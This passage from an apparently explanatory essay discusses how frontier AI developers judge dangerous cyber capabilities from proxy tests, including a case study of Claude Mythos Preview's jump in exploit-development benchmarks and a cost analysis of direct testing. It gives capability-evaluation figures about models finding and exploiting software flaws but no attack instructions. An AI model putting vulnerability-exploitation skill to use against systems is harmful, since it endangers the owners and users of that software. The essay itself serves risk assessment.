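More than half of that risk comes from the chance that she is wrong about what B requires. Once she has a good test, studying how attacks work would reduce the risk more than repeating the test. For arguments with many uncertain claims, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) uses Bayesian networks, diagrams that connect claims by conditional probabilities.

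### How developers use proxy tests

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine companies whose policies set capability thresholds, the levels at which a model would need stronger protection. For example, under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI (2026) described the framework in May as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

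Google DeepMind uses early warning evaluations with an alert threshold to check whether a model is approaching a critical capability level. A result that reaches the threshold only has to justify a closer look, and even a weak link between the tested capability and the dangerous one can be enough for that. If a model stays below the threshold, the company relies on something like an inability argument (that the model lacks the dangerous capability), which needs much stronger support. Google DeepMind (2025) combines these evaluations with a broader assessment of the model's capabilities and risks.

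Companies have drawn the inference in the running example. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reasons that models with strong coding skills may also be able to automate cybersecurity tasks. It then tests for this with knowledge questions and capture-the-flag challenges instead of relying on coding scores, which is sensible when the link between the two capabilities is moderate. But it acknowledges that safety training may have affected some of the behaviour it observed, and that a fuller evaluation would fine-tune the models for cyberattacks. Without that fine-tuning, a low score could reflect a model's refusals rather than a lack of ability.

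A test can also miss a capability if it allows the model only one response. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) reports how many of 40 capture-the-flag challenges the model solved under that limit. Real attackers can let a model try something, read the error message and try again, so failing this test is weak evidence that the model lacks the capability. Amazon also used studies with human experts, which can catch some of what the automated test misses.

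### Claude Mythos Preview

The Mythos case allows a comparison between coding scores and two security skills that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model in. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the general improvements behind both skills also made the model better at repairing flaws.

Mythos Preview's predecessor, Opus 4.6, was already good at finding security flaws. Working with Mozilla, it found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated as highly severe. But when Anthropic asked it to turn the flaws into working attacks, it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts, even though the test environment lacked some of Firefox's usual defences. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times on a version of the same task.

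That comparison exaggerates how broad the improvement was, because almost all the successful runs used the same two flaws. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes two benchmarks that provide better evidence. In ExploitBench, models try to attack the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and the hardest goal is to run any code the attacker chooses. ExploitGym covers 898 flaws in a wider range of software. The table compares the models on these tests, on software repair (SWE-bench Verified) and on reproducing known flaws from a description (CyberGym). The repair scores come from *Overview*, a summary of Anthropic's report on the model.

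| | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| **Software repair** | 80.8% | 93.9% |
| **Reproducing known flaws** | 67% | 83% |
| **ExploitGym, successful attacks using the intended flaw** | 15 | 157 |
| **ExploitBench, flaws that led to full control (of 41)** | 0 | 21 |

The results in the first two rows improved by similar amounts. The share of repair problems that the model failed fell by about two thirds, and the share of known flaws it could not reproduce fell by about half. Successful attacks increased tenfold on ExploitGym and rose from zero on ExploitBench.

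Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Some sceptics had seen little difference between it and GPT-5.5, partly because they were looking at results from an early version, which scored close to GPT-5.5, and partly because several benchmarks were nearly saturated. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks.

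The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget. In curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws may be mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious.

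One of Anthropic's own tests suggests that Mythos Preview is a real improvement over Opus 4.6 at finding flaws. Carlini and colleagues ran each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, and Mythos Preview caused more than twice as many minor crashes. Giving every model the same number of runs partly controls for effort, though one run of the newer model may cost more. The test also counts crashes, many of which may not matter for security.

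#### What coding scores should have led an observer to expect

Someone who knew in March 2026 how Opus 4.6 had done already had direct evidence that it could find serious flaws. If she then heard that its successor scored much higher at repairing software, she had reason to expect the new model to find somewhat more, and the results are consistent with that.

Exploitation was much harder to predict. Opus 4.6 scored high on coding but almost never succeeded at attacks, so coding skill at that level was clearly not enough. The observer also could not calculate a useful correlation from earlier models, because nearly all of them had failed. The next model's higher coding score should have made her more confident that it could exploit flaws, but she had no good basis for predicting a jump from two successes to 181.

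The jump may occur because an attack succeeds only if every step does. To illustrate with invented numbers, a model that completes each of ten independent steps 60% of the time would complete the whole attack about 0.6% of the time. If it completed each step 95% of the time, it would complete the attack about 60% of the time. A steady improvement in general skills could therefore produce a sudden improvement in attacks. For the same reason, one model's failure on a long task is poor evidence that the next model will also fail.

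Anthropic predicted in March that the gap between finding flaws and exploiting them was unlikely to last very long. This is weak evidence that outsiders could have predicted the gap would close soon, because Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February.

*Cyber-Zero* (2025) also offers evidence against a simple link between coding and security. It says that training focused on code fails to transfer to security tasks, though it says this to justify its own security training method. The two accounts are compatible if narrow training in software repair does little for security, while broad improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy help a lot. If so, a coding score is better evidence of security skill when the model has also improved at reasoning and long tasks. The Mythos case alone can't establish this, because people noticed it for its striking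 result, and Anthropic's statement that it did not explicitly train these skills doesn't establish how much security material was in the training data.

The case also shows how quickly an inability argument can stop being valid. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 35 challenges from Cybench, a well-known set of capture-the-flag problems, and the model solved all of them on every attempt. A developer could no longer use failure on such challenges to show that the model was safe. An early version had failed to complete a simulated attack on an industrial system within its compute limit. The April version completed what appears to be the same simulation in three of ten attempts, according to Epoch AI. Each finding of inability applies only to the version, compute limit and scaffold tested.

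### When to test the dangerous capability directly

A direct test of B is worth paying for only if some result would change the decision. Suppose that releasing a system with B would do $100 million of harm, and that restricting a system without B would waste $5 million of benefits. The developer should restrict the system if

credence in B > 5 / (5 + 100) = 0.048

Suppose also that A is necessary for B and that the developer has already run the programming test. A direct test would detect B in 90% of the systems that have it and raise a false alarm for 10% of those that don't, whatever the result of the programming test. The table gives the expected cost of each choice in millions of dollars, excluding the price of the direct test.

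| | After failing the programming test | After passing it |
|---|---|---|
| **Credence in B** | 0.06 | 0.41 |
| **Release without testing B** | 5.6 | 40.9 |
| **Restrict without testing B** | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| **Test B and act on the result** | 1.0 | 4.4 |
| **Most the direct test is worth** | 3.7 | 0 |

If the system failed the programming test, the developer should pay up to $3.7 million for the direct test. A credence of 0.06 is slightly too high for release, but if the direct test is negative, it falls below 0.01 and release is reasonable.

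If the system passed the related test, the developer should restrict it whatever the result of the direct test, because the credence in B would still be 0.07 even if the direct test found nothing. Only a more sensitive test could change that decision.

The pattern reverses when the harm is smaller. If releasing a system with B would cost only $10 million, the developer should restrict it only when the credence exceeds 0.33. A direct test is then worth about $2.2 million if the system passed the proxy test and almost nothing if it failed. Developers therefore can't, as a general rule, test directly only when a proxy test raises an alarm.

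A cheap proxy test can still save money. In the $100 million example, a developer who ran the direct test on every system would face an expected cost of $2.9 million plus the price of that test. If she ran the programming test first and used the direct test only after failures, the expected cost would fall to $2.1 million, and she would pay for the direct test 45% of the time.

Developers seldom have a good reason to judge a model's cyber skills from a coding score alone, because they can test those skills directly. Such tests can be very cheap compared with the decisions they inform. Anthropic spent about $4,000 having Opus 4.6 try to exploit Firefox flaws, and less than $20,000 having Mythos Preview search the OpenBSD operating system, which produced several dozen findings. Testers can do this work on isolated computers and report the flaws so that others can fix them. If nobody knew about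 a flaw before, the model can't have memorised it from its training data.

For capabilities that could do far greater harm, a single direct test may not be enough. If the harm were $10 billion and restriction still cost $5 million, the developer should release the system only if her credence that it has B is below 0.0005. If the system failed the programming test and a direct test then found no sign of B, her credence would still be 0.0065, more than ten times that limit. To release the system, the developer would need much more sensitive tests, or safeguards that reduce the harm if it does have B.

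Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview could significantly help people with basic technical training produce known biological or chemical weapons. It applied access controls and automatic filters without settling the question, and judged the remaining risk of catastrophe to be very low but not negligible.
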